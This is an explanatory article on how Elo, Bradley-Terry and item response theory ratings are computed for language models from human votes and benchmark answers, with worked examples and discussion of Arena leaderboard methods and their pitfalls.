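# Elo ratings for language models: rating from votes and from benchmark questions, and how the results compare with item response theory

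## What an Elo rating is, and three ways to give one to a language model

An Elo rating is a number that measures a player's strength. The difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score when they play each other. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the system for chess in the late 1950s. Other sports and online games later adopted it, and since 2023 it has been a common way to rank large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers in educational testing separately developed a similar scale through item response theory (IRT), a family of equations that give the chance of a right answer from the test-taker's ability and the properties of the question. The simplest IRT equation has the same form as Elo's.

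Both now serve the same practical need. Suppose a company wants to rank thirty language models in a single list, from strongest to weakest. For some models, it has votes from people who saw two answers to the same request and picked the better one. For others, it has test results showing how many questions each model got right and wrong. A few models have both votes and test results, and several have taken only part of the test.

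### Two kinds of record

A record of votes is a list of matches, each naming two models and the winner. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes one such record from the voting site LMArena, with 211,728 prompts (the requests models answer), 179 models and 3,779 different pairings. Those models can form 15,931 pairs, so fewer than one in four were compared directly. To rank all 179 models, we have to infer the results of the missing pairings from the matches that took place.

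Test results come as a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per question, holding 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A very small one looks like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Model A has an accuracy of 75%, and B and C have 50% each. Real matrices are far larger. Truong and Koyejo also use data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face runs as a public ranking of downloadable models. The data cover 4,416 models and 21,176 questions, or more than 93 million cells.

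When every cell is filled, accuracy is enough to rank the models. When some cells are empty, accuracy can mislead. If model B had skipped question 4, which it got wrong, its accuracy would have risen to 67% and it would have ranked above C, even though its ability was the same. A scale that places both questions and models can account for which questions each model answered.

### The expected score

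Elo's formula turns two ratings into an expected score. For models A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so if there are no draws, the expected score is the chance of winning. If A has 1250 points and B has 1150, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.56, so A's expected score is 1/1.56, or 64%, and B's is 36%.

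| Rating gap (points) | Expected score of the stronger | Odds | Natural logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 35 | 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 | 1.15 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 | 2.30 |

Every further 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A 35-point lead on a leaderboard means winning only 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the ratings were equal.

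When games can be drawn, a player's expected score can differ from their chance of winning. A player with an expected score of 75% might win three games in four and lose the fourth, or win half and draw half. Elo never specified how often draws should happen. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked out the draw rate that his procedure implies, and on their account two equal players would draw half their games. Voting sites for chatbots often let people declare a tie, so the same difference can arise there.

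The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction. Multiplying every rating by the same factor changes none either, as long as the 400 is multiplied by it too. The 400 is a convention; Szczecinski and Djebbi note that the chess federation FIDE uses it, while the football federation FIFA uses 600. A 100-point lead therefore means an expected score of 64% in chess and 59% in football. A rating of 1300 means nothing by itself, and two models rated 1300 on different leaderboards need not be similar in strength unless something on both leaderboards ties the scales together.

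Statisticians usually write the same curve with e in place of 10 and leave out the 400. Their unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, shown in the last column of the table. Because 10^(d/400) equals e^(d × ln 10/400), one logit is 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. If an IRT analysis puts one model half a logit above another, the lead is about 87 Elo points, which between two players would give the stronger one an expected score of 62%.

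### One curve, with a model or a question as the opponent

The Bradley-Terry model is the standard statistical model for paired comparisons. In logits it reads

P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

where θ stands for strength. The Rasch model, the simplest form of IRT, reads

P(model i answers question j correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − β_j))

where θ is now the model's ability and β the question's difficulty. The curve is the same, and only the opponent has changed. As Pelanek (2016), in *Applications of the Elo Rating System in Adaptive Educational Systems*, explains, Elo's formula is a rewritten Bradley-Terry model and shares its form with the Rasch model; the practical difference lies in how people estimate the numbers from the data.

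A question's difficulty is measured on the same scale as a model's ability, and equals the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. In Elo points, a model rated 1500 has a 50% chance on a question rated 1500, a 76% chance on one rated 1300 and a 24% chance on one rated 1700.

Under the Rasch model, the ratio between two models' odds of answering a question correctly is the same however hard the question is. Suppose model A is one logit above model B. On a question at B's own level, B's odds of a right answer are 1 to 1 and A's are 2.7 to 1. On a question two logits harder, B's odds fall to 0.14 and A's to 0.37, so A's are still 2.7 times B's. The ratio of their percentages does change, because A drops from 73% to 27% and B from 50% to 12%. The constant odds ratio holds only so far as the Rasch model fits. The model omits how sharply a question separates strong models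 from weak ones (its discrimination) and the chance of a lucky guess, both of which fuller IRT models add.

A 24% chance also needs interpreting when the test-taker is a language model. Truong and Koyejo point out that a person may solve a problem one day and miss it the next, while a model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next piece of text, often gives the same answer every time. The 24% then makes better sense as the share of questions of that difficulty that the model gets right, since it can hardly describe repeated tries at one question.

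### History

The idea of building a scale from comparisons alone predates Elo. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered qualities that can't be measured directly, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. The same judge may choose differently between the same two specimens on another occasion, so how often one specimen wins indicates how far apart the two are. In Thurstone's simplest case, the apparent quality of every specimen fluctuates equally, and the standard deviation of that fluctuation is the unit of the scale. If 76% of judgments favour one specimen over another, the two are one unit apart. Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct".

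Elo's chess scale is closely related to this. He set the fluctuation in a player's performance at 200 points, and a lead of 200 on his bell curve gives an expected score of 76%. The formula with base 10 and 400, which later replaced the bell curve in most uses, also gives 76%. The two differ only slightly at wide gaps. At 400 points, the bell curve gives 92% and the formula gives 91%. Pelanek attributes the odd-looking constants to compatibility with earlier chess ratings.

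The equation had appeared in chess even earlier, in a method for measuring playing strength in tournaments that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published in 1928. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* describes that paper as far ahead of its time and the field as mostly dormant for about the next 25 years. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item a positive "worth" and made its chance of winning its share of the two items' combined worth, so that an item worth 3 beats an item worth 1 three times in four. The logarithm of the worth is the θ of the modern equation. Bradley's later survey, *Paired Comparisons*, named food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the most notable applications. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several independent arguments that lead to the same formula and adds its own argument that, under plausible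 constraints, Bradley-Terry is the simplest model for paired comparisons by an explicit measure of simplicity. That may help explain why several fields found it separately.

Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician who worked on school tests, published his model in 1960. According to Truong and Koyejo, the formula was not new by then, and Rasch's contribution was the requirement that a comparison between two people should not depend on which questions they answered. The constant ratio of odds in the example of A and B expresses this requirement numerically. Some of his followers went further and argued that questions that break this rule do not belong in the test. Other IRT researchers prefer to keep such questions and change the equation.

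The United States Chess Federation adopted Elo's system in 1960, and FIDE did in 1970. The system reached education when developers of adaptive learning software, which picks exercises to suit each student, began to treat a student's answer as a match between the student and the exercise. Pelanek surveys such systems, among them Math Garden for arithmetic and a program for practising geography facts. Elo appealed mostly because it was convenient. IRT usually needs many answers and nontrivial estimation before the software can use it, whereas sequential Elo, the original procedure, adjusts the ratings after each answer and can follow a student whose skill is changing. This last advantage matters much less for a language model with fixed weights, because it does not learn between test questions.

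Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS opened in 2023, brought the method to language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. Truong and Koyejo say this is exactly the procedure that Thurstone proposed in 1927, with chatbot answers in place of handwriting.

### Three kinds of match

The meaning of a language model's rating depends on what counts as a match. In Chatbot Arena, a match is a vote between two answers. This requires no answer key, so the method works for a letter of condolence as well as for an arithmetic problem. However, it is somewhat unclear what the rating measures, because people may vote for the more helpful answer, the more accurate one or the one in the nicer style, and their reasons are not recorded in the vote.

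An analyst can also make matches between models from test questions. When two models have answered the same question and only one was right, that model wins. If both were right or both wrong, the analyst either counts a draw or drops the question. In the small response matrix, A beats B on question 3 and ties with it on the other three. A beats C on questions 2 and 3, loses to it on question 4 and ties with it on question 1. A matrix of 100 models and 1,000 questions has 100,000 answers, but its 4,950 pairs of models each meet on 1,000 questions, which makes 4.95 million matches. These matches contain no more evidence than the 100,000 answers, so an analyst who treats them as independent will be far too sure of the ratings.

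The third way is to treat each question as the model's opponent, as learning software does with students and exercises. A right answer counts as a win for the model and a wrong answer as a win for the question, so every cell of the matrix is one match, and the questions get ratings too. In the small matrix, question 1 lost all three of its matches and would end up with a low rating, while questions 3 and 4 won two of three. Question ratings can be computed from the same matrix or taken from elsewhere, for instance from the results of human contestants who tried the same problems earlier.

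The curve is the same in every case, but a 100-point lead means different things for votes and for questions. With votes, leaving ties aside, it means that people prefer the model's answer to its rival's 64 times in 100. With questions, it means that the model's odds of answering correctly are 1.8 times its rival's, so the model has a 64% chance where its rival has 50%, and a 94% chance where its rival has 90%. A model whose answers are agreeable and well organized but often wrong could well have a 100-point lead in votes without having one on questions. The company with thirty models could calculate a single set of ratings from its votes and test results, but the ratings would mix how much people like a model's answers with how often they are correct, in proportions that depend on the data it happened to have.

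## Computing ratings from head-to-head votes

An analyst can turn votes on pairs of answers into ratings by updating the ratings after each vote (sequential Elo) or by fitting them to all the votes at once (a Bradley-Terry fit). The analyst also has to decide how to count ties, where to set the scale's zero, and how large a margin of error to give each rating. The choice of method matters most, because sequential Elo can produce different ratings from the same votes if they are processed in a different order.

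Each vote should record the two models, the winner or a tie, and the time. Voters should not know which models they are judging. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names, according to its *FAQ*. The matches also have to connect every model to all the others, either directly or through other models. If the models in one group have been matched only against each other, no method can determine how that group compares with the rest.

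### One update at a time

Sequential Elo gives every model the same starting rating and goes through the matches in order. After each match, model A's rating changes to

R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

where S_A is A's actual score (1, ½ or 0) and E_A is the score its rating predicted. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. K is the step size, the most points a single match can move a rating.

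Take the two models from the earlier example, with A at 1250 and B at 1150, so that A's expected score is 0.64.

| Result | S_A − E_A | A's change with K = 32 | A's change with K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | +0.36 | +11.5 | +1.4 |
| Tie | −0.14 | −4.5 | −0.6 |
| B wins | −0.64 | −20.5 | −2.6 |

If B wins with K = 32, A drops to 1229.5 and B rises to 1170.5, which shrinks the gap from 100 points to 59. With K = 4, the same upset leaves a gap of 95. An upset moves the ratings further than an expected result does, and even a tie lowers the favourite's rating.

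A large K gives more weight to recent matches. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), that suits a chess player who is improving quickly, and the United States Chess Federation lowers K as a player completes more games. A copy of Chatbot Arena's early ranking code on Hugging Face uses K = 4 and a starting rating of 1000.

### The same matches in two orders

Suppose two new models, A and B, both start at 1000 and play four matches, winning two each. The table shows the rating updates with K = 32 if A's wins come first and if B's wins come first.

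| After match | A's wins first: A | A's wins first: B | B's wins first: A | B's wins first: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1016.0 | 984.0 | 984.0 | 1016.0 |
| 2 | 1030.5 | 969.5 | 969.5 | 1030.5 |
| 3 | 1011.7 | 988.3 | 988.3 | 1011.7 |
| 4 | 994.7 | 1005.3 | 1005.3 | 994.7 |

When models A and B start with equal ratings and win two votes each, their final ratings depend on the order of the votes. With K = 32, if A wins the first two votes and B wins the last two, B finishes 10.7 points ahead. A gains 16 and 14.5 points for its wins, while B gains 18.8 and 17.1 because it is rated lower than A before each of its wins. Reversing the order puts A ahead by the same amount. With K = 4, the final gap is 0.2 points.

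More votes do not fix this. Suppose two equally strong models play only each other. Under the update rule, the effect of any one match on the gap between their ratings halves after about 7 further matches at K = 32, and after about 60 at K = 4. Ratings computed from ten thousand votes at K = 32 therefore depend almost entirely on the last few dozen. However many votes are processed, the gap keeps fluctuating around zero, with a standard deviation of about 76 points at K = 32 and 26 points at K = 4. This is tolerable for a chess player whose form varies, because the same updates keep the rating current, but a language model with fixed weights has no changes in form to track, so the fluctuation is pure noise.

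### Why the order matters

The update rule is one small step towards the ratings that a Bradley-Terry fit would give. The Bradley-Terry model assigns a probability to every possible result of a match. The logarithm of the probability it gave to the result that actually occurred is

ℓ = S_A × ln E_A + (1 − S_A) × ln(1 − E_A)

This is the log-likelihood of one match. With strengths in logits, its slope is S_A − E_A with respect to A's strength and the negative of that with respect to B's. Moving A's strength by a small multiple of its slope makes the observed result slightly more probable under the model. Converted to points, that step is Elo's update, where K = 32 corresponds to a multiple of 0.18 and K = 4 to 0.023.

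In machine learning this procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. "Gradient" means slope, and "stochastic" means that each update uses one randomly arriving observation instead of the whole data set. (Minimizing the negative log-likelihood by descent is equivalent to maximizing the log-likelihood by ascent.) Szczecinski and Djebbi derive Elo's rule this way and note that Király and Qian had made the connection in 2017. Elo had relied on intuition and never stated what quantity his rule should optimize.

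The derivation shows why sequential Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches. Sequential Elo computes each match's slope at the ratings left by the previous matches, takes one step, and never returns to that match. To find the best ratings for the whole record, an analyst would instead add up the slopes of all the matches at the same set of ratings, take a step, and repeat until the ratings stopped changing. Match order wouldn't affect the result, because a sum is the same in any order.

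### Fitting all the matches at once

A Bradley-Terry fit completes the job that sequential Elo starts. It looks for the strengths that maximize the likelihood of the full record. If w_ij is the number of times model i beat model j, the log-likelihood is

ln L = Σ w_ij × ln[ 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j)) ]

with the sum running over every ordered pair of models. The function has a single peak, apart from the freedom to add a constant to every strength, so any competent optimizer arrives at the same gaps. In practice the analyst can use ordinary logistic regression. Each match becomes a row with +1 in one model's column, −1 in the other's and 0 elsewhere, and the fitted coefficients are the strengths.

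With only two models, the rating gap can be worked out by hand. If A wins three of four matches against B, the likelihood is highest when A's chance of winning is 75%, which means odds of 3 to 1 and a lead of 191 points. If a third model, C, has played only B and lost two of three matches, B's odds against C are 2 to 1, a lead of 120 points. Multiplying the odds gives A odds of 6 to 1 against C, a lead of 311 points, although the two have never met.

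Suppose A and C then play twice and win once each. Those results differ from the predicted 6 to 1, so no set of ratings can match every result exactly, and the fitted odds of A beating C fall between 1 to 1 and 6 to 1.

| Gap | Before A meets C | After A and C win one match each |
|---|---|---|
| A above B | 191 | 111 |
| B above C | 120 | 28 |
| A above C | 311 | 139 |

Adding two matches changed every rating gap, including those between pairs that played no new match. At the peak of the likelihood, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A has won four of its six matches. The new ratings give it a 65.5% chance of winning each of its four matches against B and a 69.0% chance in each of its two against C, for a total of 4.0 expected wins. Anyone can use this equality to check a published fit.

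A model that has won all its matches has no finite rating, since raising its strength always makes its record more likely. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil penalize large strengths, which keeps the solution finite and unique when data are scarce. The penalty also pulls the ratings of models with few matches towards the middle.

### Ties and the anchor

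Analysts usually count a tie as half a win and half a loss, so it contributes ½ ln E_A + ½ ln(1 − E_A) to the log-likelihood. They often implement this by entering every decisive vote twice and every tie once in each direction. They must then halve the weights, because otherwise the software counts each vote twice and reports confidence intervals that are too narrow by a factor of 1.4.

Dropping ties changes the scale. If model A wins 50 votes against model B, ties 30 and loses 20, counting each tie as half a win gives A a score of 65% and a lead of 108 points. Without the ties, A has 50 wins in 70 matches and a lead of 159 points. Rating gaps are therefore not directly comparable between leaderboards that treat ties differently, even if they have the same voters and models.

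The half-win rule also implies the draw rate that Szczecinski and Djebbi found implicit in Elo's procedure. Under that assumption, a player with expected score p wins with probability p², draws with probability 2p(1 − p) and loses with probability (1 − p)². At p = 0.64, that means 41% wins, 46% draws and 13% losses. If the real share of ties is different, the ratings can still order the models sensibly, but they will give the wrong probability of an outright win. Szczecinski and Djebbi's variant, κ-Elo, adds one parameter that adjusts to the observed frequency of draws.

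Only the differences between ratings matter, so a leaderboard must choose an anchor for the scale. It can fix one reference model at a set value or fix the average rating. TTS Arena's *Ranking*, which covers text-to-speech systems, centres its ratings around 1500 so that they look like familiar Elo scores. Fixing a reference model helps when new models keep arriving, because with a fixed average, adding many strong models would lower the ratings of models that have not changed.

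Angelopoulos and colleagues describe multiplying the fitted coefficients by 400 and adding 1000, a change they call "purely cosmetic". It doesn't affect the predictions, but the reader needs to know the coefficients' units. With a factor of 400, a 400-point gap means 10-to-1 odds only if the coefficients are base-10 logarithms. Coefficients in logits need a factor of 174 instead.

### Intervals

Without a margin of error, readers may take every gap between ratings seriously. The bootstrap is the simplest way to get one. From 50,000 votes, for example, the analyst draws 50,000 at random with replacement, so some votes appear several times and others not at all, and then refits the ratings. After 1,000 repetitions, each model has 1,000 ratings, and the range that holds the middle 95% of them is its interval. To get an interval for the gap between two models, it is better to compute the gap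 in each repetition and take the range that holds the middle 95% of those gaps.

A formula based on how sharply the log-likelihood falls away from its peak also gives the standard error, without the repetitions. For two evenly matched models with n decisive votes between them, the standard error of the gap is about 347/√n points. With a thousand votes, that is 11 points, or a 95% margin of about ±22 points. Detecting a true gap of 15 points takes at least 2,000 direct votes, and a gap of 7 points takes more than 9,000. A joint fit also uses matches against other opponents, so a leaderboard can reach the same precision with fewer direct votes.

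Both methods treat the votes as independent, so their intervals are too narrow when one person casts hundreds of votes or many people submit the same prompt.

### What the early Elo leaderboards got wrong

When language-model leaderboards first adopted Elo, most used the sequential form. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how reliable the resulting ratings were. They simulated 1,000 matches between two models, with the first model's chance of winning set at 51%, 55% or 60%, and started both ratings at 1400. They shuffled the same outcomes into up to 10,000 different orders and recomputed the ratings for each. They also varied K from 1 to 64, a range that includes the values chess uses for experienced players (16) and novices (32).

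When the stronger model had a 60% chance of winning, the ratings were stable. When its chance was near 50%, ratings computed from a single ordering of the votes often put the weaker model on top, and a larger K made this worse. The paper's main recommendation is to average the ratings over at least 100 orderings, which removed most of the instability.

However, averaging over orders removes only the noise that comes from the order of the matches. If A's true chance of winning is 51%, there is still about a one in four chance that B wins the majority of 1,000 matches, and averaging over more orders will not then put A ahead. A bootstrap would show this uncertainty because it resamples the matches, whereas every shuffle contains the same wins.

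Boubdir and colleagues also examined transitivity, the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. They simulated matches of A against B and B against C, but none of A against C. In one scenario, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time. With K = 1, the ratings averaged over 100 match orders were 1496 for A, 1343 for B and 1361 for C, which wrongly ranks C above B. With K = 16, they were 1526, 1341 and 1333, which is the correct order.

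The paper presents this as evidence that transitivity is fragile in Elo ratings. The results support a narrower reading, that the K = 1 updates were too slow to recover the simulated models' order. Boubdir and colleagues suggest this themselves when they call K = 1 possibly too conservative. A 75% win rate implies a gap of 191 points between A and B. The K = 16 run reached 185, but the K = 1 run had reached only 153 when the matches ended. C started at 1400 and played only B, so its fall in rating still lagged behind B's. Real preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, but this experiment could not have shown that because its simulated models had a perfectly consistent order.

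In the test on human votes, people compared Flan-T5 and Dolly models on 400 prompts, and the analysis excluded ties. Flan-T5-XXL beat the smaller Flan-T5-XL 64% of the time, and their ratings hardly depended on K or on the order of the votes. Dolly-v2-7b beat Dolly-v2-12b 51% of the time, and their ratings were volatile when computed from a single order. With at most 400 votes, a 51% share has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so no method could determine from these votes which Dolly model people preferred, and a good procedure should have reported a tie.

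### How practice changed

LMSYS, which ran Chatbot Arena, also found "considerable variability" in its sequential ratings. It tried to find a K that kept ratings stable but still let new models rise quickly. It then settled on averaging the ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the votes, and based its confidence intervals on their spread across shuffles. These intervals were too wide because they reflected the volatility of the sequential procedure rather than uncertainty about the models.

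In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, LMSYS switched to a Bradley-Terry fit with bootstrap intervals. It argued that chess was a poor guide because federations and players need a method they can apply locally, one game at a time, whereas LMSYS held every vote in one place. It added that most models stay the same, unlike chess players. LMSYS found that the average ratings from the two methods were very similar and the rankings almost the same. The intervals improved, becoming wider for newly added models with few votes. The switch would have mattered far more if LMSYS had been publishing ratings computed from a single ordering of the votes with a large K.

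The method assumes that a model's strength is fixed, but companies can change a model without changing its public name. LMSYS had been pooling votes for different versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version had 1201 points and the June version 1152, which gives the older version an expected score of 57% against the newer one. LMSYS could not tell whether people preferred the older version, because the visitors or their prompts might have changed over the summer and the older version had never faced the models that joined later. It brought the March version back into the Arena to collect direct comparisons, and after 1,000 new votes that version was still performing well.

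### How Arena computes its scores in 2026

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena is now a company and that people had submitted more than 10 million comparisons to it by June 2026. Arena still fits a Bradley-Terry model, but it has changed much of the procedure around it.

A new model's rating takes at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, to stabilize, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Before computing the ratings, software removes suspect votes, such as those from conversations in which the visitor asked a model for its name. Votes involving retired models stay in because they still help rate the models they were compared with.

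The fit then weights the votes. Some models appear in far more battles than others, because they have been on the site longer or because Arena samples new and leading models more often. Since July 2025, each battle has had a weight inversely proportional to how often battles of its kind appear, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The weights matter because a model may do better against some opponents than its rating predicts, and without them its score would depend on how often Arena paired it with those opponents. If a single scale described voters' preferences perfectly, the weights would make no difference on average. Arena acknowledges that weighting makes the scores vary more and widens the intervals.

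The fit can also account for influences other than the models' strength by adding a coefficient for each one to θ_A − θ_B. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into battles partway through. It found that these votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat, so it added a term for each. Similar terms adjust for the style of an answer.

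For the intervals, Arena replaced the bootstrap with a formula in July 2025, after checking that the two agreed closely. The method is in the open-source package that powers its leaderboards. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* illustrates the package with votes released that July, and four of the ten models in its sample output look like this:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118 to 1131 |
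| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (March) | 1098 | 1082 to 1114 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078 to 1108 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073 to 1086 |

Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's position. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Among the ten models in the sample, the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro could rank anywhere from 2nd to 6th.

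Arena cautiously treats models with overlapping rank spreads as tied. In the same output, o3 has 1079 points and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick has 1067, and their intervals overlap. But if the errors in the two ratings are independent, the 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the data favour o3. Overlapping intervals are therefore weak evidence that two models are equal. For a decision between two particular models, the interval for the gap between their ratings is more informative than their separate intervals.

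Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of four ranking methods. Glicko, a relative of Elo common in online games, gave the most consistent results, especially when some models had many more matches than others. Glicko tracks the uncertainty in each player's rating and changes the rating more when the uncertainty is large. The researchers found that the Bradley-Terry fit was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and that it could make a newer model appear stronger than it was. They also found that Elo's rankings depended heavily on its settings.

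A newcomer with few votes is more likely to be rated too high or too low by chance. The interval around its rating shows this risk, and a leaderboard can account for it without changing the rating method. For example, TTS Arena ranks systems by the lower end of the interval, so a newcomer has to accumulate votes before it can reach the top. Arena sorts by the score itself, so readers have to check the rank spread to see the uncertainty.

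### How small the gaps at the top are

On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard, with 9.2 million votes. The last column below shows the results of applying Elo's formula to the published scores.

| Rank | Model | Score | Expected score of the first-ranked model against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 | 51.0% |
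| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 | 52.9% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 | 53.7% |
| 15 | Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1493 | 54.9% |

First and third place are 15 points apart, so the leader would win about 52 of 100 votes between them, leaving ties aside. Someone who tried both for an afternoon probably wouldn't notice the difference. Even the 15th model would win about 45 of 100 votes against the leader. Arena can measure differences this small because it has millions of votes, but a company choosing among these 15 models would usually do better to compare price, speed or results on its own tasks.

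Sequential Elo with chess settings can't rank today's best models, because a single vote at K = 32 puts two equally rated models 32 points apart, about the gap between 1st and 15th place.

### When sequential Elo still makes sense

A Bradley-Terry fit gives old votes the same weight as new ones, which is a weakness when the players change. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that the "benefit, and drawback" of the sequential approach is that it never converges. It therefore follows changes that a joint fit would average away. They used it for RedTeam Arena, which ranks models, target phrases and human players together. The human players can improve with practice, even if the models stay the same.

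Sequential Elo also suits data that arrive as a stream when ratings are needed immediately. An update takes one line of arithmetic and requires only the two current ratings and the match result, so a system can discard each match after processing it. A program could use rough sequential ratings to choose which two models to show the next visitor, while a nightly fit produces the published ranking.

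The choice between sequential ratings and a joint fit is less clear when a company updates a hosted model without announcing it. Sequential ratings would drift towards the model's new strength, but with K = 4 and only two models playing each other, they would need about 60 matches to move halfway there, and noise could hide a modest change. If the date of the update is known, it is better to treat the two versions as separate models in a joint fit, as LMSYS did with GPT-4.

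When models stay fixed, sequential Elo works better if K shrinks as votes accumulate, so that the ratings can settle, and if the ratings are averaged over many shuffles of the votes. With both changes, it is a slow way to approximate the Bradley-Terry fit, which a laptop can compute directly for most private collections of votes.

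## What moves a vote-based rating besides the model's quality

The Bradley-Terry model predicts each vote only from the strengths of the two language models being compared, with no term for the prompt, the voter, the date or the style of the answers. When these affect the votes, they also affect the ratings, sometimes by widening or narrowing all the gaps between models and sometimes by changing the models' order.

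### The mix of prompts

Suppose people compare a strong model with a weak one on only two prompts. The first asks for the capital of France. Both models answer "Paris", so voters split evenly if they have to pick one. The second asks for a difficult computer program, and 90% of voters prefer the strong model's answer. The gap between the models' ratings then depends on how often each prompt comes up.

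| Share of easy prompts | Strong model's share of votes | Rating gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 382 |
| 20% | 82% | 263 |
| 50% | 70% | 147 |
| 80% | 58% | 56 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 |

The two models are the same in every row. A prompt that is far too hard has the same effect as an easy one, because two useless answers are also difficult to tell apart.

Giving each prompt a difficulty, as the Rasch model does for questions, would not fix this. Both models face the same prompt, so its difficulty cancels out: (θ_A − β) − (θ_B − β) = θ_A − θ_B. The prompt has to multiply the gap instead:

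P(A beats B on prompt x) = 1 / (1 + e^−a_x(θ_A − θ_B))

Here a_x is the prompt's discrimination, which is zero for the capital of France prompt and large for the program prompt. If prompts differ only in discrimination, changing the mix of prompts changes the gaps between ratings but not the order of the models. The order can change when some prompts favour one model and others favour another.

The mix of prompts on Arena has changed a good deal. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Maths, coding and longer conversations also became more common. A model unusually good at Russian could have gained rating points from this shift without improving.

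A model that left the site before the change could not have gained from it, because all its votes come from the older mix. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. The battles shifted from the first task to the second during the simulation, and retiring D halfway through produced a different ranking from keeping it. Because they chose the win rates, the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking but doesn't measure how much it distorts Arena's.

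The usual remedy is to fit separate ratings for each category of prompt, such as coding or Chinese, and Arena publishes leaderboards of this kind. An analyst can also train a language model on past votes to predict each model's strength from the text of the prompt, instead of giving each model one fixed strength. A company can then weight the ratings by the requests it receives. Category ratings are less precise because they use fewer votes, and a category with a tenth of the votes has a margin of error about three times as wide.

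Developers can also train a model on the kind of prompts Arena receives. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on data that was 0%, 30% or 70% Arena conversations, then tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts with a language model as the judge. Its win rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, a gain of about 200 Elo points. Its score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard involves no human votes and does not represent the live site, so the 200 points may overstate what such training would gain on Arena itself. Recent Arena prompts are still useful preparation, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

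### Voters who tell answers apart better or worse

Voters also differ in how well they distinguish a good answer from a bad one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, give each annotator k a discernment parameter, written here as c_k:

P(annotator k prefers model i to model j) = 1 / (1 + e^−c_k(θ_i − θ_j))

If two models are one logit apart, an annotator with discernment c = 2 prefers the stronger one 88% of the time, and one with c = 1 prefers it 73% of the time. At c = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and at c = −1 the annotator prefers the weaker model 73% of the time. The method estimates the ratings and the discernment parameters together, so votes from annotators with c near zero hardly move the ratings.

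Reversing the sign of every rating and every c in the equation leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the fit could rank the models in reverse order. When Liu and colleagues ran the fit from five random starting points without a constraint to prevent this, it produced one order twice and the reverse order three times. They therefore require the c values to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most annotators vote responsibly.

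The am-ELO paper tested its method on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023, keeping only annotators with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people, 20 models and 4,321 votes. To test stability, it corrupted the votes of up to half the annotators by randomizing them, turning them into ties, flipping the winners or mixing these changes, then checked how many pairs of models kept their original order. am-ELO had only about 30% as many inconsistencies as sequential Elo or an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, except when all the corrupted votes became ties, which hardly affected any method. It also identified the corrupted annotators with an accuracy score (F1) of 90% or more.

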